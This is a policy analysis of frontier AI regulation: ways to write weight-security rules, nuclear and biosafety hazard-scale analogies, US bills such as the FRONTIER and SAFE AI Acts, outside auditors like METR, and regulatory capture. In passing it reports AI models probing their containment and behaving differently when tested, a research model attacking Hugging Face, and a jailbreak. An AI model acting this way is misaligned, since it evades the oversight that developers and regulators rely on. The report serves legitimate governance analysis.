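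- Named control: the developer must use hardware to limit the data leaving machines that hold the weights to 100 kilobytes a second.
- Named outcome: the developer must ensure that ten professional hackers with €1 million would have less than a 1 percent chance of copying the weights.
- Published plan: the developer must publish how it protects the weights from copying, follow that plan, and explain any change within 30 days.

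| | How easy to enforce | How to evade it | How fast it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named control | Easy: try to send data faster than the cap | Leave open a route the rule does not mention | Fast, as models and attacks change |
| Named outcome | Hard: needs long testing or expert judgement | Choose assumptions that favour the developer | Slowly |
| Published plan | Easy if the plan is specific | Promise very little | Whenever the developer stops updating it |

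An inspector could check the cap in an afternoon by sending out a file and timing it. At 100 kilobytes a second, copying Heron takes about 69 days. But if the rule covers only the main connection, a developer could obey it and still have an uncapped backup link. The cap would also protect less over time. If better training methods put Heron's abilities into a model a tenth the size, a thief could copy that model in a week even if its developer obeyed the rule.

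IAPS's *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* recommends a detailed catalogue of controls, written by either the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. An agency such as NIST could revise a catalogue much faster than Congress could amend a statute, and could add the backup link as soon as someone noticed it. If the Forum wrote the catalogue, though, the industry would be setting its own minimum requirements.

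The named outcome covers the backup link because it covers every route. It also becomes stricter without an amendment, since €1 million will probably buy better hacking tools each year. But compliance is hard to prove. A red team would have to fail in 299 independent attacks before a regulator could rule out a success rate above 1 percent, and nobody is likely to pay for that. The developer would have to offer a safety case instead, which might pass only because it assumed that the hackers would use familiar methods. Even a real theft might not prove a violation, because the thieves could have had a budget of €10 million.

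Legislators usually avoid such numbers. In September 2026, US senators were discussing a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Such a duty can cover careless conduct that nobody thought to list. But developers would not know what counts as reasonable until an official or a judge decided, perhaps after an accident.

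A published plan lets a state attorney general compare what Heron's developer promised with what it did. If the plan includes the 100-kilobyte cap and an engineer removes the cap, the violation is clear. If the plan promises only "appropriate limits on data transfer", a violation would be almost impossible to show.

The best argument for published plans is that governments do not yet know which controls to require. Singer and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warn that early rules may entrench ineffective policies and late ones may leave society exposed. They propose a "trust but verify" approach. Companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check that evidence. They present California's SB 53 as a first step that will produce evidence for later laws, and argue that the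 state needs a stronger system for evaluating models. Such a system is important because SB 53 does not require audits, and without checks the law might mainly produce evidence about what companies are willing to publish.

The three forms can also work together. A statute could state the outcome, an agency could keep a short list of minimum controls, and the developer could publish a plan explaining how its controls achieve the outcome. For Heron, the cap would be on the list, and the plan would have to account for every other route out of the building. If an inspector then found a route missing from the plan, the developer could not cite the cap as a defense.

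### Nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels

Supporters of stricter rules often point to industries where the government already matches safeguards to the level of danger. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal that names no author, would have federal agencies write a common hazard scale for AI, with required safeguards at each level. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would contribute. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish it within six months. The proposal models the scale on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

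The Energy Department has three hazard categories, based on how far the harm from an accident could spread. In Category 1 it could be significant beyond the site, in Category 2 across the site, and in Category 3 only close to the accident. For most facilities, the category depends on how much of each radioactive material is present. If there are several materials, analysts divide each quantity *q* by the threshold *T* for that material and add the results:

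q₁/T₁ + q₂/T₂ + … ≥ 1

A building that holds 60 percent of the threshold amount for one material and 50 percent for another has a total of 110 percent, so it crosses the threshold even though neither material would do so alone.

Under this category, the operator must analyse what could go wrong and propose controls, and the department reviews the analysis. The category does not supply a complete list of safeguards, so this is closer to a safety case with government approval than to a checklist.

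Biosafety levels are much more specific about controls. At level 1, scientists can work on an open bench with a sink nearby. Level 2 adds restricted access and safety cabinets for work that could spray infectious droplets. At level 3, air flows into the laboratory and people enter through two sets of self-closing doors. Level 4 requires sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply. A laboratory starts from these levels and also assesses the particular work. Growing large quantities of a microbe may call for a higher level than testing a patient's sample for it.

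In today's frontier frameworks, OpenAI's "High" and Anthropic's "ASL-3" are different standards, each written by the company that has to meet it. Under a common federal scale, each level would mean the same thing at both companies, and a regulator could see which of them was falling short.

The comparison is weaker for measurement. An inspector can weigh plutonium, and its hazard will be the same next year, but Heron's measured abilities would vary from one test to another. There is also no way to add 60 percent of a biological threshold to 50 percent of a cyber threshold.

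Nuclear rules also depend on knowledge that AI engineers lack. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that the law allows a nuclear plant to operate only if its mechanisms are understood so deeply, and it has so much redundancy, that operators can often recover even from several unprecedented failures. Nobody understands a large language model that well. Confidence in a required AI safeguard would therefore be based mostly on past tests, and the safeguard could fail under conditions the testers never tried.

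Biosafety laboratories are also designed to keep microbes inside, and no biosafety level covers distributing them to the public, whereas AI companies usually want millions of people to use their models. A thief can copy a model's weights without anything going missing. AI models also sometimes search for flaws in their containment or behave differently when they are being tested, which microbes do not do.

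These differences make biosafety levels a better guide to containing a model during research than to releasing one. Agencies could probably agree on a few broad levels in six months, but they would have less success choosing the right safeguards for each. Any scale would need frequent revision, or it would go out of date like the compute thresholds.

### Proposals in Congress

Three detailed bills on frontier AI were under discussion in Congress in early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

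| Proposal | Who sets the mitigations | Who checks them | What can follow failure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Developer, subject to federal minimum requirements | Private auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest companies | Daily fines; emergency orders | Replaced by a revised version |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Mostly the developer; no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | Government can block a dangerous model | Bill, without its original Republican co-lead |
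| SAFE AI Act | Government | Government evaluators inside companies | Civil penalties, liability and blocked release | Bipartisan discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department, through licensing | Independent verification organisations | No approval, so no release | Introduced in the Senate |
| Cantwell's framework | NIST | Government and independent experts | No release until the model passes an audit | Principles, not a bill |
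| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal agencies, through the hazard scale | Federal examiners inside companies | Liability and penalties, described mainly for defence AI | Policy proposal |

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Its duties increase with a company's size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must report serious incidents and publish a transparency report when deploying it. A company with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must also publish and follow a framework and undergo a yearly audit. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending must retain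 an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department.

An audit establishes whether the company followed its framework, while an IVO judges whether the mitigations are good enough. The July bill defines "good enough" as mitigation that ensures a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This sounds sensible but has an odd result for very useful models. In the earlier worked estimate, Heron added 1.8 successful attacks a year without safeguards and 0.09 with them. If each attack causes $1 billion in damage:

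expected harm without safeguards = 1.8 × $1 billion = $1.8 billion a year

expected harm with safeguards = 0.09 × $1 billion = $90 million a year

If Heron brings benefits worth $10 billion a year, they outweigh the risk with or without safeguards, so on a literal reading Heron passes with none. A better test would be whether each available safeguard prevents more harm than it costs. A $50 million filter that prevents $1.71 billion in damage would then clearly be necessary.

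Each violation could cost up to $1 million per day. A violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, or about 1.8 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. That is much harder to ignore than a one-off fine of $1 million.

The July bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent risk of a catastrophe, meaning at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. The secretary would have to state the basis for each order and what the company must do to have it lifted. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order.

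Anthropic had none of these protections when the Commerce Department restricted Fable in June. Based on the public evidence, the Fable jailbreak probably would not have met the bill's standard of imminent catastrophe. The bill would make these orders the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model on that ground, but officials could still cite another reason, such as the risk of diversion to a foreign military.

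The regulator could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. Without that power, the compute threshold would become less useful over time, because some highly capable models already fall below 10²⁶ operations and raising the figure would exclude more of them.

Trahan's revised bill no longer blocks stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three bills because it contains no binding federal safety standards. Trahan has said she is still talking to Obernolte, who has not formally joined the bill.

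### The SAFE AI Act and other federal standards

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. They released draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties, emergency powers over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and freedom for states to adopt stronger protections. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

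The draft would require models to meet safety standards set by the government. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment, so the law would cover a research model like the one that attacked Hugging Face, at least before the company's staff began to use it widely. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This would give a company a reason to keep looking for weaknesses, because it could lose money over one that neither it nor the evaluators had found.

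The draft also goes further than the other bills in limiting the speed of AI development. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, cap how fast companies' AI capabilities grow and require a stated level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these requirements could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of its provisions would begin in July 2028. At the recent pace, companies could release several generations of models before then. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but until the safety standards existed, officials would have to use those powers without them. That could repeat the uncertainty over Fable in June.

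Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see it as a formal version of the Trump administration's current approach. Licensing gives the public the most protection before release if the licensing body is competent. It also gives that body the most power to delay a harmless model or favour a company it likes, so the criteria would have to be public.

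Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, also wants models to pass an independent audit before release. According to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), NIST would write measurable standards in consultation with other agencies and update them regularly. It would write separate standards for open-source models, which makes sense because users can remove an open-weight model's refusals. *Guardrails for growth*, a UK House of Commons committee report, also calls for stronger safeguards for open-source models.

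*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes giving federal examiners full access to facilities and models during development, an approach borrowed from the oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. The examiners would cover only national security, not content moderation or business decisions. The penalties are much less developed. The detailed ones appear in a section on military and intelligence uses, where companies could be liable for knowingly concealing serious risks or recklessly ignoring warning signs. The proposal leaves unclear what would happen to a consumer chatbot if its developer disagreed with the examiners.

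### Who wants the government to set the standards

In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 20 organisations asked Senate leaders on 16 September to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards. They also asked for compulsory independent audits and for states to keep the right to go further than federal standards. The signatories include Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, as well as AI safety groups. They argued that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models, and that companies decide how much to disclose when transparency is voluntary.

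The break-in at Hugging Face and the weakened company frameworks support the coalition's case against self-regulation. But the coalition does not say in its letter what the standards should be, and an agency told to write them would face all the difficulties of measuring whether mitigations are adequate. Government-set standards could also be weak, particularly if officials copied what the leading companies already do.

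Some large developers now accept a bigger role for the state. Microsoft wants compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also wants governments to set safety and robustness standards that build on existing industry practice, while keeping authority over the requirements. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require developers, hosting companies, and business and individual users to secure the systems they control. Including hosting companies would help with open-weight models, whose developers may not control the machines that run them.

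Anthropic circulated its own draft bill among lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would also override some state AI laws. Anthropic said the draft reflected proposals it had advocated since June.

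Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic has an interest in limiting a power that the government had just used against it. But a narrow power also makes arbitrary orders less likely, and the July FRONTIER Act set a similar level of harm for its emergency orders. The word "imminent" is more troubling, because a model with poor security might not threaten anyone until a thief had spent months preparing an attack with it, and by then blocking its release would achieve nothing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after the criticism.

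### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows that an outside reviewer can add a lot. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Using internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August Risk Report and concluded that the company had understated the acceleration.

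That is a valuable correction to a document that guides Anthropic's safety decisions. A reader with only the published report would have had little chance of finding the error.

But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public can read METR's conclusion but can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster, which is plausible for a description of how the company speeds up research. A regulator could read such evidence in confidence and tell the public whether it supported the conclusion.

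METR also depended on Anthropic's cooperation for access. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the largest companies would have to give their IVO unredacted materials at any time. If an IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. A voluntary reviewer that finds the same danger may have to rely on the company to act.

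Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A developer in a hurry may well choose an auditor it already knows, and a hiring deadline does not settle what the auditor may inspect or publish.

Employees sometimes know about violations that auditors miss. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. An engineer who knows about an unregistered copy of the weights could save an auditor months of searching, but only if the engineer can report it safely.

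### Expertise and regulatory capture

A government that sets detailed standards needs people who understand the models. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July bill creates the responsible official, an under secretary for AI security, in a single line of its definitions. That official would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks, license IVOs, write rules on conflicts of interest and define when a changed model counts as new. The bill allows 180 days for these rules. The EU's AI Office is already short of staff, and the US office would also need time to recruit. This makes the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay easier to defend, although a law could introduce simple duties such as incident reporting much sooner.

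People with the relevant expertise often move between government, research and AI companies. Since working on the Carnegie report, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was on its advisory group, has joined OpenAI. Another of its writers, Michael Chen, now works at California's Office of Emergency Services. These examples show how hard it would be to staff a regulator with experts who have no past or future ties to the industry. The report discloses the moves, and they are not evidence that its conclusions are biased.

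Regulatory capture occurs when an agency starts to serve the industry it oversees. It can happen without bribery, because officials may rely on companies for technical advice or hope to work for them later. Resident examiners also risk becoming too deferential because they spend every day with the people they are supposed to challenge, and critics have accused bank examiners of this. An agency could rotate its examiners every year or two and have a second team repeat some of their work.

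Private evaluators have a more direct conflict if the developer pays them. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's draft would allow such payments as long as they did not depend on the results. That rule prevents developers from paying more for a favorable result, but a developer might still not rehire an evaluator who reports an embarrassing problem. The regulator could remove much of this pressure by choosing the evaluator and collecting the fee itself. The July FRONTIER Act instead has the developer hire the IVO, and relies on licensing rules and a yearly report to Congress on whether IVOs are independent.

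The level of detail in a rule also affects how industry could capture the regulator. A rule that requires only a vague outcome leaves officials enough discretion to excuse almost anything if they are sympathetic. If the rule lists specific controls instead, industry has more to gain from influencing whoever writes the list. Publishing the criteria and the reasons for each decision would help in both cases.

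### Small developers and conflicting state laws

Detailed rules cost small companies proportionally more. If a full review costs $5 million, it takes 0.1 percent of a company's revenue when that revenue is $5 billion, but 10 percent when it is $50 million. The July FRONTIER Act deals with this by exempting smaller companies from audits and IVOs.

A company's size is an imperfect guide to how dangerous its models are, however. A company that built a highly capable model for $800 million would fall below the bill's $1 billion spending test and would not need an audited framework. A better exemption would depend on both size and capability. A small company whose model passed a dangerous capability threshold would then need the same protections as a large one, because the harm a thief or terrorist could do with the model does not depend on the developer's revenue. Public funding could perhaps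 cover the tests, but the requirement could still prevent some small companies from releasing their best models.

Companies also object to following several sets of rules. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry but must be a single statute that overrides state law. Londoño believes experience with other digital technologies shows that a patchwork of state rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating.

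Laws can differ without conflicting. A developer that reports every incident within New York's 72 hours also meets California's usual 15-day deadline. It may have to file two forms and pay two sets of lawyers, but it can still comply with both laws. They would conflict if one state required a company to publish something that the other required it to keep secret. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois are similar enough that conflict is not yet a serious problem, though it could become one if many more states wrote their own technical standards.

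Overriding state law also reduces protection if the federal replacement is weaker. The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. It would have preserved laws that apply to everyone, so a public nuisance claim like California's suit against OpenAI might have survived. The Senate proposal discussed in September would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By December, none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws.

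Congress could reduce the duplicated work without taking that power from the states. For example, it could create one incident form that every state accepts, due by the shortest state deadline. A state that wanted stricter security for model weights could still require it.
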